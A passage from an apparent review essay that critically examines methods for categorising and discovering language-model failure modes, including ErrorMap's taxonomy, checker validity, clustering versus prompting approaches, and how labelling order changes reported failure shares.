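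Missing elements turned up in answers from 82 of the 83 models, and Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that researchers have paid too little attention to them. But some of these omissions depend heavily on the reference answer. In one example, a user asks what the medicine Tasmar contains. GPT-4o names the active ingredient, tolcapone, and explains what the drug is for. The reference answer also lists 13 inactive ingredients, including talc and two iron oxides, so the categoriser labelled the error "Omission of Required Ingredient List". GPT-4o's reply would have satisfied many users, though not someone with an allergy.

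The definition of a failure also favours this category. Many open-ended tasks have graded scores, and ErrorMap treats an answer as a failure if it scores below a threshold, apparently 70% of the maximum (printed in the study as 0.7%). Correct but incomplete answers will often score below this threshold, and "missing required element" is the natural description for them.

These percentages probably give each dataset equal weight, however many failures it supplied. They can't be simple shares of the 7,049 failures, because logical reasoning errors, at 9.1%, would then number about 640, and a separate breakdown counts 947 in three benchmarks alone. If every failure counted equally, logical reasoning might well come first, as it does in another of the study's lists, which Ashury-Tahan and colleagues describe as ordered by frequency. Which error is most common in current models therefore depends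 on how the datasets are weighted.

The categoriser's instructions prohibit overlapping categories, but the subcategories still overlap. "Answer selection error" includes choosing the wrong option after correct reasoning, and "missing required element" contains a very similar entry called "Answer-Choice Mapping Failure". "Inappropriate refusal" also includes the opposite error, failing to refuse a prohibited request.

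A fixed list is most useful for comparing target models, because any bias of the categoriser affects them all. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues applied the 17 categories to every failure of two Google models on HELM Capabilities, a group of five general benchmarks. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 4.8 points higher than Gemini 1.5 Flash on average, and most of its advantage came from fewer computation errors and less incomplete reasoning. If gpt-oss-120b labels too many errors as computation errors, it probably does so for both models, so the difference between them is still informative.

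### How many errors are reasoning errors?

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report that about 44% of the errors on MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Omni-MATH, three benchmarks known for requiring reasoning, have little to do with reasoning. These errors are more technical, such as computation errors, missing elements or miscounting. If this is right, a low score on these benchmarks is poor evidence of weak reasoning.

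The share of reasoning errors depends on which categories count as reasoning. It is 44% of the 2,744 errors when four categories count: logical reasoning, incomplete reasoning, incorrect identification and specification misinterpretation. The table gives the share under a narrower and a wider definition.

| Categories counted as reasoning errors | Remaining errors |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning and incomplete reasoning only | 62% |
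| The same two, plus incorrect identification and specification misinterpretation | 44% |
| The same four, plus computation | 22% |

The wider definition is easy to defend, because ErrorAtlas counts "faulty derivations", meaning faulty chains of reasoning, as computation errors, along with miscalculations. In one published example, the target was given a geometry problem about the regions that nine planes create. It used a formula for planes in general position (roughly, no two are parallel and no four meet at one point), but the nine planes did not meet that condition, and it answered 166 instead of 48. ErrorAtlas classes this as a computation error, although the categoriser's own summary attributes it to a false assumption about the planes, which most teachers would call a reasoning error.

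There was probably also a calculation error, which the summary doesn't mention. The standard formula for nine planes in general position gives 1 + 9 + 36 + 84 = 130 regions, not 166. A single label can't record both errors, and the false assumption is the more important one because even a correct calculation would have produced the wrong answer.

The cubes problem is also hard to classify, since it adds to the 44% only if it is labelled "missing required element" rather than "incomplete reasoning". The table shows an extreme case, in which one large category moves entirely across the border between reasoning errors and other errors. But the 44% could be too high or too low, because some entries under "incorrect identification" may be gaps in knowledge rather than reasoning errors. The safest conclusion is that a substantial minority of the errors on these benchmarks, and perhaps a majority,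 are not errors of logic.

### The taxonomy rebuilt with Qwen

To test whether the taxonomy is robust, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues built it twice more. The first time, they reworded the prompt, changed the examples and sampled 15% of all failures instead of 10%. The second time, they sampled 5% and used a smaller categoriser from Alibaba's Qwen family, listed in the study as qwen-30b-thinking. They then matched the new categories to the original 17 by hand. The table shows about half of these matches.

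| Original category | Qwen, 5% sample | Reworded prompt, 15% sample |
|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning error | Conceptual Misunderstanding; Causal Misinterpretation | Logical Reasoning Error |
| Computation error | Calculation Error; Incorrect Formula Application | Numerical Computation Error; Syntax or Code Generation Error |
| Missing required element | Overlooking Constraints; Failure to Follow Instructions; Constraint Violation | Missing Required Content; Policy Violation; Tone/Style Mismatch |
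| Unit conversion error | Incorrect Data Handling | Incorrect Data Handling |
| Irrelevant or extraneous content | – | Redundant or Extraneous Output; Irrelevant or Off-Topic Generation |
| Factual error | – | Factual Inaccuracy |
| Counting or enumeration error | – | Statistical or Probability Miscalculation |
| Tool or API usage error | – | Incorrect API/Parameter Usage; Edge-Case Oversight |
| Error detection failure | – | – |

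The reworded prompt with the larger sample recovered 15 of the 17 categories, a recall of 0.88. It missed only "false positive detection" and "error detection failure", which together account for less than 2% of errors. It also produced two categories that matched nothing in the original, for a precision of 0.88. Qwen recovered nine of the 17, a reported recall of 0.52. All its categories matched something in the original, for a precision of 1.00.

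Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that different models find similar common errors "without significant gaps". They report that Qwen covered eight of the ten most common categories, but by the percentages in the table of common categories above, it covered seven, missing irrelevant content, factual errors and counting errors. The nine categories it recovered in total account for about 73% of the errors in ErrorAtlas. That overlap is considerable, but a developer relying on Qwen's list would have had no category for factual errors or for misuse of tools, even though 14 of the 35 datasets test tool use.

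The model and the sample size changed together, so the test can't show which caused the gaps. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues suggest that the amount of data may be critical, but that seems unlikely for the more common categories. A 5% sample would contain about 3,500 failures, including roughly 250 with irrelevant content and 200 factual errors if the published percentages are about right. Even if the true numbers were half as large, Qwen would have had plenty of examples. For the rarest category, "error detection failure", the expected number is about 25, and a categoriser could easily merge those into another category.

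Qwen's size, the way it tends to divide errors, and chance are more plausible explanations. The study doesn't include a repeat of the original set-up, which would show how much the list varies by chance. It also doesn't make clear whether Qwen wrote the labels for individual failures or only grouped labels from gpt-oss-120b. Running gpt-oss-120b with a 5% sample and Qwen with a 10% sample would help separate the effect of the model from that of the sample size.

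Qwen wrote 17 categories, the same number as in ErrorAtlas, so its low recall isn't due to a short list. It divided the errors differently. Three of its categories, all about instructions and constraints, correspond only to "missing required element" in ErrorAtlas, and its "Causal Misinterpretation" is listed as a match for both logical reasoning errors and specification misinterpretation. Arbuzov and colleagues include ErrorAtlas among their examples when they point out that somebody has to choose how finely to divide errors.

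Other researchers make that choice themselves. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) study how language models reason about documents and mark each reasoning step as supported or unsupported. A Qwen model described more than 30,000 faulty steps, and a clustering program sorted most of the descriptions into 138 groups, which people then merged into eight categories. If they had stopped at 20, the result could have been just as accurate, but it would have looked like a different set of failure modes.

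Some of the hand-made matches are loose, which also raises the scores for the rebuilt taxonomies, as it did in the comparison of categorisers on CLIP. "Incorrect Data Handling" counts as a match for "unit conversion error", although wrong unit conversion is only one of many ways to mishandle data. "Incorrect Category or Label" counts as a match for "answer selection error". Without these two matches, Qwen's recall falls to 7/17, or 0.41. The version with the reworded prompt has loose matches too, including "Data Retrieval or Lookup Error" for "naming or symbol error". Removing that match, the unit conversion match and the match between probability and counting would lower its recall to 12/17, or 0.71.

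Broad categories can also hide disagreement between models. In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026), three judge models read 3,000 records in which other models had looked for security flaws in code. The judges had no list to choose from and wrote 324 different labels for the errors they found. Of these, 313 fit into eight classes the researchers had already defined, and the other 11 covered 21 of more than 41,000 recorded errors. This supports the idea that different models notice the same general kinds of error. But it doesn't show that the three judges chose the same class for the same record, and a class broad enough to include dozens of labels will make almost any two models look alike.

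### The same failure under a reworded prompt

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also tested the first stage, in which gpt-oss-120b explains individual failures. They ran it with the original prompt and two new versions, then compared the labels from each new version with the original labels. Because the labels are free-form, they measured the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each pair, which averaged 53%.

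That number is hard to interpret. "Missing temporal specification for midnight setting" and "missing explicit time reference" describe nearly the same mistake, but their similarity is only 0.21. The researchers therefore read 100 pairs themselves. In 45, the labels expressed the same idea, but one covered only part of the other. In another 30, one label was more specific than the other. In the remaining 25, the labels named different errors.

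Rewording the prompt changed the diagnosis for about a quarter of the failures. People might not be more consistent, since they also often explained the same failure differently in the study by Chirkova and colleagues. Some of the 25 changes might also have occurred if gpt-oss-120b had run twice with the same prompt.

Unstable labels don't necessarily make the category percentages unstable. If as many errors move from "computation" to "logical reasoning" as move the other way, both shares stay the same. Two different labels can also fall into the same category. For example, "dropped two solutions" and "no proof of uniqueness" are both missing elements. A systematic shift is more serious, and changing the instructions can cause one. When Beesetty gave a judge model the instructions written for human labellers, its agreement with the labellers rose from a kappa of 0.147 to 0.636. Ashury-Tahan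 and colleagues could check for such a shift by assigning all three sets of labels to the 17 categories and comparing the percentages.

### What 92% accuracy measures

The researchers also used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model from another family, as a check. It first read each failure with gpt-oss-120b's analysis and judged whether the analysis correctly explained the error. It accepted 89% of the analyses for ErrorAtlas, 90% for the two Gemini models and 94% for a separate taxonomy of MMLU-Pro, an average of 91%.

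The second test checked the assigned categories. The checker received an error with two category names, the one gpt-oss-120b had assigned and another picked at random from the same taxonomy, and chose the better fit. It chose the assigned category 92% of the time on average, well above the 50% expected from random guessing.

But the second test can barely detect the most likely mistake, choosing a neighbouring category. If a labeller files every case of incomplete reasoning under "missing required element", the alternative will be the correct category in only one of 16 trials, because ErrorAtlas has 17 categories. In the other 15, the checker compares the near miss with something less suitable, such as "inappropriate refusal" or "unit conversion error", and will usually prefer the near miss. A labeller that was never right could therefore score about 94%. The same labeller would score only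 about 75% on the MMLU-Pro taxonomy, which has five categories, so the actual result of 91% there is more reassuring.

Models agree less often when they choose from the whole list of error categories. Three models labelled the reasoning steps in Pham and colleagues' benchmark, choosing from only four error categories for each type of task. All three agreed on whether a step was faulty in 79.2% of cases and on the error category in 62.1%. Two of the three were Qwen models, so three unrelated models might have agreed less often.

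The results of the first check are also hard to reconcile with the changes under reworded prompts. If the checker rejects 9% of analyses under either of two prompts, then at most 18% of failures have at least one rejected analysis. Yet the two prompts led to different diagnoses in about 25% of cases. If both estimates are accurate, the checker would accept two different diagnoses of the same failure in at least 7% of cases. Sometimes both may be right. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues give the example of a model claiming that messenger RNA carries amino acids to the ribosome, which could be a factual error or a confusion about what different molecules do. In other cases, the checker may accept any explanation that sounds plausible.

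The researchers also report that 95.2% of the errors fall within ErrorAtlas's main categories. High coverage is easy to achieve with categories as broad as "specification misinterpretation", and it is weak evidence that each error is in the right one.

### MMLU-Pro: a comparison with people

People had already analysed errors on one of the benchmarks. *MMLU-Pro* (2024), which introduced a harder successor to a widely used multiple-choice test, analyses 120 of GPT-4o's wrong answers. It attributes 39% to faulty reasoning, 35% to missing knowledge, 12% to calculation errors, 4% to misunderstanding the question and 10% to other causes.

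Ashury-Tahan and colleagues had ErrorMap write a new taxonomy for this benchmark alone. It produced five categories: logical reasoning errors, factual errors, mathematical mistakes, misinterpretation of the prompt and incomplete answers. They report that the distribution for GPT-4o was similar to the human one, except that two of ErrorMap's categories matched a single human category and ErrorMap had no "other" category.

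This is the best evidence that ErrorMap's categories resemble those a person would write. But with only 120 cases, the 39% for reasoning has a margin of error of about nine points either way, so quite different distributions could count as similar. The human analysis was also public more than a year before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, so the categoriser may have learned the usual headings from it or from similar analyses. The study also lacks a control run without failures, such as the one Tong and colleagues used.

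The result is also hard to reconcile with ErrorAtlas. In the combined breakdown for MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Omni-MATH, only 69 of 2,744 errors are factual, or about 3%. If 35% of the MMLU-Pro errors were gaps in knowledge, as the human analysis found for GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro could have supplied at most 197 errors, even if all 69 factual errors came from it. That is only 7% of the total, which is implausibly little for one of three large benchmarks.

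More likely, ErrorAtlas puts many gaps in knowledge under other headings, such as "incorrect identification" or "logical reasoning error". A target that doesn't know which enzyme a drug blocks might name the wrong one, and a labeller could call that an incorrect identification. gpt-oss-120b wrote both taxonomies, so the categoriser stayed the same. Changing the sample and the available categories alone seems to have moved a large share of the errors from one heading to another.

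### Is checking easier than generating?

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues acknowledge that using language models to analyse the mistakes of language models is "somewhat circular". They argue that verifying and comparing are generally easier than generating, but add that this may not always hold. A model that can't solve a problem might still recognise where another model's solution departs from a correct one.

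ErrorMap makes good use of this. In the cubes problem, the categoriser could read the three solutions in the reference answer instead of having to find them. Correct answers from other models can also show the intermediate steps, which many reference answers leave out. ErrorMap is probably weakest on questions that no other model answered correctly, because the categoriser has no successful attempt to compare with the failure. These questions may also reveal the most about the limits of current models.

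A successful attempt can contain faulty steps. In Pham and colleagues' test set, 49.5% of the reasoning records with at least one unsupported step reached the correct final answer. The share may be lower elsewhere, because the test set consists of cases on which the judge models disagreed. A categoriser that derives its requirements from a successful attempt could include a faulty step among them and then penalise the target for leaving it out.

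The defence also fits the checker better than the categoriser. Explaining a failure is largely a generating task. As Ashury-Tahan and colleagues say when describing their checks, the categoriser has to produce a coherent explanation, often over several steps, while the checker only accepts or rejects it. The 25 changed diagnoses out of 100 suggest that explaining a failure is hard even with the right answer available.

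One of the published analyses contains an obvious mistake of this kind. DeepSeek-V3 was asked which later Soviet policy best fitted a 1931 speech in which Stalin warned that Russia had suffered repeated defeats because it was backward. It chose the launch of Sputnik, but the reference answer is the creation of the Warsaw Pact. gpt-oss-120b writes that DeepSeek-V3 "never mentions the Warsaw Pact", but DeepSeek-V3 discusses the pact as the last of its ten options, describes it as a military alliance against NATO, and rejects it. The final label, a misinterpretation of historical context, may still be right, but part of the evidence for it is false.

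Checking is easier in this case, since anyone can search the answer for the words "Warsaw Pact". But Qwen2.5-72B's 91% acceptance rate doesn't show whether it does this, because nobody knows how many of the analyses it should have rejected. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues could test this by inserting known mistakes into correct analyses, such as a false statement about the target's answer or a cause taken from a different failure, and counting how many the checker detects.

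## Known failure patterns: can prompting or clustering recover them?

An evaluator can also test a categoriser by establishing some of the target's failure patterns beforehand and checking whether the categoriser finds them. Stringham and colleagues tested four methods this way. GPT-4o wrote the descriptions in all four, so the scores reflect differences between methods, not between models.

A disappointing earlier result prompted the test. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) taught people rules about when to rely on an AI model. The lessons improved accuracy by 5.2% when people used a model to look for traffic lights in noisy images, but had no effect when people used a language model to answer questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The language model's errors may have followed no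 pattern, or the method may have failed to find one.

### Where the known patterns came from

Stringham and colleagues used the existing labels in two sets of questions. MathCAMPS has 4,900 school mathematics problems, each labelled with one of 49 teaching standards, such as solving linear equations in one variable. MMLU labels each question by subject, and the researchers used the mathematics and health subjects. They counted a label as a known failure pattern if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the target fails at least a third of the questions with that label.

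GPT-4o had one known failure pattern on MathCAMPS, which covered 11.2% of its errors, and GPT-3.5 Turbo had five, which covered 37.6%. The researchers tested only GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, where two health subjects and all five mathematics subjects qualified as failure patterns.

These labels describe what a question is about, not what went wrong in the answer. If a target tends to stop after the first step, as the one on the school website may, no teaching standard would match that failure, so a categoriser that found it would get no credit.

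### Four methods with the same describing model

The first method, Direct, puts all the wrongly answered questions into one prompt and asks GPT-4o what they have in common. The second, D5, is an earlier method for describing differences between two sets of texts. It shows GPT-4o both wrongly and correctly answered questions, collects candidate descriptions, and has GPT-4o check which descriptions apply more often to the wrongly answered ones.

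The other two methods group embeddings before GPT-4o describes the groups. IntegrAI, Mozannar and colleagues' method, looks for regions with many errors, then describes each region and refines the description using counterexamples. Mapper graphs divide the questions into small overlapping clusters and merge neighbouring clusters as long as merging raises the product of error ratio and coverage. GPT-4o then describes the failures in each merged cluster, using the prompt from Direct.

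The table gives the average rating of the best match for each known pattern. The checker, o3-mini, rated matches from 1 to 5.

| Target and questions | Known patterns | Direct | D5 | IntegrAI | Mapper graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MathCAMPS | 1 | 3.00 | 2.67 | 3.00 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, MathCAMPS | 5 | 3.67 | 2.40 | 3.13 | 3.00 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, MathCAMPS | 7 | 2.86 | 3.29 | 3.00 | 3.62 |
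| Claude 3 Opus, MathCAMPS | 4 | 3.92 | 3.33 | 3.00 | 3.67 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, MathCAMPS | 7 | 3.66 | 3.43 | 3.05 | 3.00 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, MMLU mathematics | 5 | 4.47 | 2.93 | 2.40 | 4.53 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, MMLU health | 2 | 3.50 | 2.83 | 2.67 | 1.67 |

Direct has an average rating of 3.58, D5 2.98 and IntegrAI 2.89. Mapper graphs average 3.25 on the six cases for which they have a score. Stringham and colleagues checked some descriptions by hand and found that those rated 4 generally have enough detail for teaching, while those rated 3 often omit something important. By that standard, Direct comes close to recovering the known patterns but falls short.

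The differences are larger than they look, because low scores are hard to get. All four known patterns for Claude 3 Opus involve fractions. In a published example, o3-mini rated the description "requires addition of fractions" against each pattern and gave scores of 3, 2, 3 and 3. A list containing only that description would therefore score 2.75, almost as much as IntegrAI's full list for Claude 3 Opus.

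The checker seems reliable, since its ratings of Direct's descriptions differed from a person's by only 0.05 points on average. But the reported spread comes from running o3-mini three times, so it doesn't show how much the scores would change if GPT-4o wrote new descriptions.

The researchers also gave each method the target's written reasoning along with the questions. The results were mixed, and Direct's score on MMLU health fell from 3.50 to 2.17. In some cases where scores fell, the descriptions focused more on a problem's complexity or number of steps and less on mathematical concepts. The number of steps could be a real cause of failure, but this test can only score such a description as a poor match.

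### Why Direct did better than IntegrAI

Stringham and colleagues leave this question open. Whether a method relies on prompting or clustering doesn't explain the scores well. D5, which relies on prompting, did about as badly as IntegrAI, while mapper graphs, which rely on clustering, did better than both on average.

The wording of the prompt is one likely reason Direct scored higher than IntegrAI. Direct prompts GPT-4o to avoid vague words such as "complex". For abstract algebra, Direct's description mentioned field extensions, eigenvectors and cyclic groups and received a 4. IntegrAI's description was about "complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning" and received a 3. Mapper graphs, which use the same prompt as Direct, also scored higher than IntegrAI, although their clusters differ from IntegrAI's too.

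IntegrAI's settings were also a poor fit for MathCAMPS. The researchers required each region to contain at least 3% of the data, or 147 of the 4,900 problems, but a standard has only 100 problems on average. A typical region would have to mix several standards, making it harder to describe precisely. This can't be the whole explanation, because IntegrAI scored even lower on MMLU mathematics, where each subject makes up a much larger share of the data.

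Embeddings may also group questions by their story instead of the skill they require. In one MathCAMPS problem, a truck driver adds 21/36 and then 26/42 of a gallon of fuel to a tank containing 9 gallons. Embeddings could place this problem near others about driving, though the difficulty is in adding fractions. In Direct, GPT-4o does the grouping and can disregard the story.

The test's design probably also contributed to Direct's high score on MMLU mathematics. Every subject in the test counted as a failure pattern, so GPT-4o only had to name the topics in its input. D5 looks for what separates failures from successes, and a subject may not separate them well when the target model does badly in all five subjects.

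Stringham and colleagues taught 20 people IntegrAI's original descriptions from 2023, and 18 of them became better at predicting when the language model would fail, even though the descriptions were imprecise. Poor descriptions therefore only partly explain the earlier result, which was based on how many questions people answered correctly. Someone may know that the model is unreliable on a question and still be unable to answer it.

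The same study shows that loose wording can mislead people. Participants correctly predicted the model's success or failure on 64% of questions about moral scenarios before the lesson, but only 12% after it. They probably applied a description of sociology questions, which the model handles well, to the questions about morality.

### A test that clustering won

Known patterns can also be artificial. In *EvalTree*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) chose ten weaknesses for each of two benchmarks, one of mathematics problems and one of real chatbot conversations. They generated results for an imaginary target model that was more likely to fail on questions involving those weaknesses. The advantage over real results is that the list of true weaknesses is known to be complete.

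EvalTree first has a language model describe the ability each question requires, leaving out the question's specific content. It embeds these descriptions, divides them into clusters and sub-clusters, and has a language model summarise each one. It then uses a statistical test to find clusters where the target model's accuracy is significantly below a chosen threshold. If the model is weak in algebra overall but handles basic operations well, EvalTree searches the sub-clusters within algebra for the ones where it is weak.

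At most list lengths, EvalTree's F1 was higher than the best F1 either rival reached at any length. One rival was TextDiff, a prompting method that compares samples of failed and successful questions, much as D5 does. So clustering can beat prompting, perhaps because EvalTree clusters descriptions of abilities instead of the questions themselves. The error descriptions in *ProbeLLM*'s embeddings serve a similar purpose.

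F1 also penalises false patterns, unlike the recall score in Stringham and colleagues' test. But the artificial weaknesses are abilities, which EvalTree also uses to build its tree, so the test may favour EvalTree. Zeng and colleagues didn't test Direct, so the two studies don't show which of the leading methods is better.

### Many suggestions and a statistical filter

A developer can ask for a long list of descriptions, rather than a short list of good ones, and use the target's results to shorten it. *Language Models can Categorize System Inputs for Performance Analysis* (Sobhani, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) does this in three steps. First, a language model reads batches of inputs and suggests categories. The second step drops a category if a model can't confidently decide whether it applies to at least two of 20 sample inputs. Finally, a model assigns the inputs to the remaining categories,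 and a program compares the target's performance in each category with its overall performance.

In one run on about 1,000 requests to chatbots, the first step produced 128 categories. The clarity check removed entries like "Multi-Step Problem Solving with Domain Knowledge", leaving 67. Removing near-duplicates and categories with ordinary performance left seven.

With so many suggestions, some will look like weaknesses by chance. Sobhani and colleagues therefore chose categories using 30% of the data and tested them on the rest. When they compared Llama 3 70B with Claude 3 Opus, five categories reached this test, but only requests to make a text more professional showed a statistically significant difference. People preferred Llama's answers in 35% of those requests, compared with 52% of all cases.

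A filter like this can remove a poor categoriser's bad suggestions, but it can't add the real failure modes the categoriser missed. Suppose a target has ten real failure modes. One model suggests 40 descriptions that include eight of them, and a weaker model suggests 40 that include four. A perfect filter removes every false description from both lists, so both have a precision of 1, but recall is 0.8 for the first model and 0.4 for the second. A developer who saw only the weaker model's filtered list would find no false descriptions and could easily assume the list was complete.

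Sobhani and colleagues acknowledge that their categories depend on the model used to suggest them and may vary between runs. They used GPT-4 to suggest categories in one experiment and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in others, but never compared the two on the same data.

The filter also needs enough data. On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, GPT-4o solved 60% of all tasks but only 37% of those involving network operations, a significant drop. The researchers also report that CodeLlama 70B, a weaker model overall, does better than GPT-4o on network operations and web scraping. But the percentages fit CodeLlama solving 23 of 59 network tasks to GPT-4o's 22, and 20 of 48 web scraping tasks to GPT-4o's 19, so each lead appears to be only one task.

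### Grouping tasks by which models fail them

Saban (2026), in *FailureScope*, reduces the language model's role further by grouping tasks mainly by which models fail them. If the same models fail two tasks, the tasks may require the same ability even when their texts look unrelated. Saban collected results from 18 models on six benchmarks and kept the 1,253 tasks that at least one of four leading models failed. Each task is represented by

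z = [α · z(text) ‖ (1 − α) · z(results)]

where z(text) is an embedding of the task, z(results) lists which models passed it, and ‖ means that one list follows the other. With α set to 0.1, the text has very little influence. A clustering program found 25 groups, most of which combine tasks from several benchmarks.

To check whether the groups are real, Saban used the silhouette score, which compares how close each task is to its own group with how close it is to the nearest other group. The score ranges from −1 to 1, and the groups scored 0.14 in the run used for the check. Saban then shuffled each model's results among the tasks 1,000 times, which keeps the model's pass rate but breaks any link with the other models' failures. The shuffled versions averaged −0.085, and none reached 0.14.

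This permutation test is weaker than it sounds, because Saban kept the original groups instead of rerunning the clustering on the shuffled results. A clustering program finds groups even in random data, and those groups will fit the data they came from better than a shuffled copy. A stricter test would rerun the clustering after every shuffle and compare the new groups' scores with 0.14. Saban decided against this because of the computation required.

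A more basic problem is that many of the recorded failures seem more likely to come from faulty prompts or scoring than from a lack of ability. All four leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet, failed 453 of the 500 tasks from MBPP, a collection of mostly basic Python exercises, and 356 of the 500 from MMLU, though such models normally do well on both. Faulty prompts or scoring would also explain why Saban found programming and general-knowledge tasks in the same groups, since tasks that every model fails have the same pattern of results, whatever their subject.

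A language model still has to name the groups. GPT-5.4 reads the five tasks nearest the centre of each group and writes a label, such as one about gaps in astronomy knowledge. If the scoring is at fault, the label makes a technical error look like a weakness in the model being tested.

Saban had a smaller model, GPT-5.4-nano, label 15 groups from an earlier version. It agreed with GPT-5.4 on the type of failure for 11 of them, but kappa was only 0.25 because most groups had the same label. For the other four, GPT-5.4 labelled the failure as faulty reasoning and GPT-5.4-nano labelled it as missing knowledge. GPT-5.4-nano also rated only 55% of sampled tasks as fitting the name of their group.

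The groups can be useful even if their names are wrong. Saban used them to choose 50 test tasks for a model left out of the clustering, then ranked the groups by how badly the model did. The correlation between this ranking and the one from all tasks was 0.81 (Kendall's tau, where 1 means identical order), compared with 0.34 when the 50 tasks were chosen at random. With 100 tasks, choosing evenly from the benchmarks worked about as well as using the groups.

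### When a person makes the final judgement

In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) tested how much model quality matters in a tool that suggests which of an AI agent's actions a person should review first. When they used weaker models to summarise and embed the actions, the first confirmed problem still appeared, on average, within the first four actions on the tool's list.

In this tool, the summaries only help decide what the reviewer sees first. The reviewer can open the original record, so a clumsy summary may slow the review a little without leading to a wrong conclusion. Participants in Stringham and colleagues' study had only the descriptions, and a vague one led directly to wrong predictions.

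Human review may not fully make up for a weak model. *Hodoscope* measures how soon the first problem appears, not how many different problems a reviewer would eventually find. A reviewer can correct a misleading summary after opening the record, but not if the action is so far down the list that nobody reads it.

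## Compositional Collapse: a failure category that changed with the prompt

A sensible failure mode can still give misleading results if the labeller applies it badly. Beesetty tried to measure one failure mode, Compositional Collapse, across 12 target models, and at first it seemed to be the most common failure in every one. Little of that result held up after Beesetty changed the order in which a program tested the categories, had people label some of the same failures, and gave the labeller new instructions.

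In Compositional Collapse, the target notices a required part of a problem and then drops or misapplies it. In Pens, the target answered 36 because it left out the two returned pens. This counts as Collapse if the target's working mentions the return, but not otherwise. The answer is 36 either way, so the labeller has to read the working. A slip in multiplying 12 by 3 wouldn't count as Collapse.

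### Twelve targets and one labeller

The problems come from mGSM-Symbolic, a multilingual set of school mathematics problems that reuses each story with different numbers. Beesetty used 22 problems built from eight stories. The targets answered each problem in nine languages, and the study includes 11 languages overall. Removing 60 records with technical faults left 2,316. Beesetty points out that these are far from 2,316 independent problems, and that the number of stories, eight, is a fairer measure of the test's variety.

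To label each record, Claude Sonnet 5 read the question, the reference answer and the target's response, and judged whether the final answer was right. It then checked for three failure modes, quoting evidence for each or writing "none". The second mode, Reasoning Drift, covers responses that start correctly but make an error in a later step that spreads through the rest. The third, Format Instability, covers broken layouts and applied to only one group of problems. A fourth category, Mismodeling, covers any remaining failures.

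The targets gave 1,546 wrong answers. Their accuracy ranged from 0.54% for Neural-Chat-7b to 70.20% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

### When one failure fits two categories

Suppose a cyclist rides for two hours at 12 kilometres an hour, has a puncture, and rides for three more hours at 8 kilometres an hour. How far does she ride? The target writes that her speed falls to 8 after the puncture. It correctly works out 24 kilometres for the first part, but then calculates 3 × 12 = 36 for the second and answers 60 instead of 48.

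A labeller could quote the line about the lower speed as evidence of Collapse, because the target stated the change and then didn't use it. It could also quote "3 × 12 = 36" as evidence of Drift, because the early steps are right and the error carries through to the total. Both labels are correct, but Beesetty's program keeps only the first category with any evidence. It originally tested Collapse first, so the cyclist's problem would have counted as Collapse.

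Of the 1,546 failures, 775 (50.1%) had evidence for more than one category, and in 761 of those the two categories were Collapse and Drift. Beesetty swapped the two tests and ran the program again on the evidence Claude had already quoted. The leading category changed for 11 of the 12 targets. The table shows the leading category and its share of failures for five of them.

| Target | Collapse tested first | Drift tested first | Failures with evidence for several categories |
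|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Collapse, 62.5% | Collapse, 51.6% | 10.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Collapse, 66.1% | Drift, 54.2% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Collapse, 50.0% | Drift, 77.4% | 38.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12b | Collapse, 78.3% | Drift, 74.3% | 57.1% |
| Neural-Chat-7b | Collapse, 90.2% | Drift, 73.9% | 72.3% |

The program's three tests can run in six orders. Across these orders, Collapse's share of all failures ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%, and it was the largest category in only three. The share is highest when the program tests Collapse first, because it then includes every failure with some evidence of Collapse, and lowest when the program tests Collapse last, because it then includes only failures with no evidence of anything else. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only one can't tell which of these it measures.

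Beesetty withdrew the claim that Collapse is the dominant failure but kept the figure behind it, now reported as the share of failures with any evidence of Collapse. This share doesn't depend on the order in which the program tests the categories, though it equals the figure the program gives when it tests Collapse first. By the same measure, 64.7% of the failures show Drift.

The order also affects comparisons between targets, which a fixed labeller is supposed to make fair. With Collapse tested first, Claude Sonnet 5 has 12.5 points more Collapse than DeepSeek-V4-Pro. With Drift first, the gap is at least 29 points, because Claude Sonnet 5 still has 51.6% Collapse, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro can have at most 22.6% once the rest of its failures are labelled Drift. Results change more for targets with more failures that fit several categories, and these tend to be the weaker targets. Four targets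 with an accuracy below 10% supplied nearly half of all the failures, and 62.6% of their failures fitted several categories, compared with a still large 38.7% for the other eight targets.

This can also happen when the labeller is an ordinary program. In *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, Prejzner (2026) tested three Polish-focused models, at several levels of compression, on tasks that require software tools. The program sorted the failures with a similar first-match rule. For one model, PLLuM, it labelled 130 of 140 failures as wrong arithmetic, but reversing the order of its checks would have changed 101 of the 140 labels.

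Sometimes there is a good reason to test for one failure before another. Another model in that study often put a tool's name in the wrong field of its request. The software rejected the request, so the tool never ran. This left evidence of both a protocol error and a missing tool call. Testing for the protocol error first makes sense because it caused the missing call. The cyclist's case offers no such reason to prefer one order, because Collapse and Drift describe the same mistake.

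An evaluator can avoid the choice by recording every category that fits, as *ProbeAgent* does. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that making raters pick one option loses information when several are reasonable. This can lead an evaluator to choose the wrong model as a judge. The researchers compared how well five commercial models rated toxic text. The model that looked best under the usual method performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for multiple reasonable answers.

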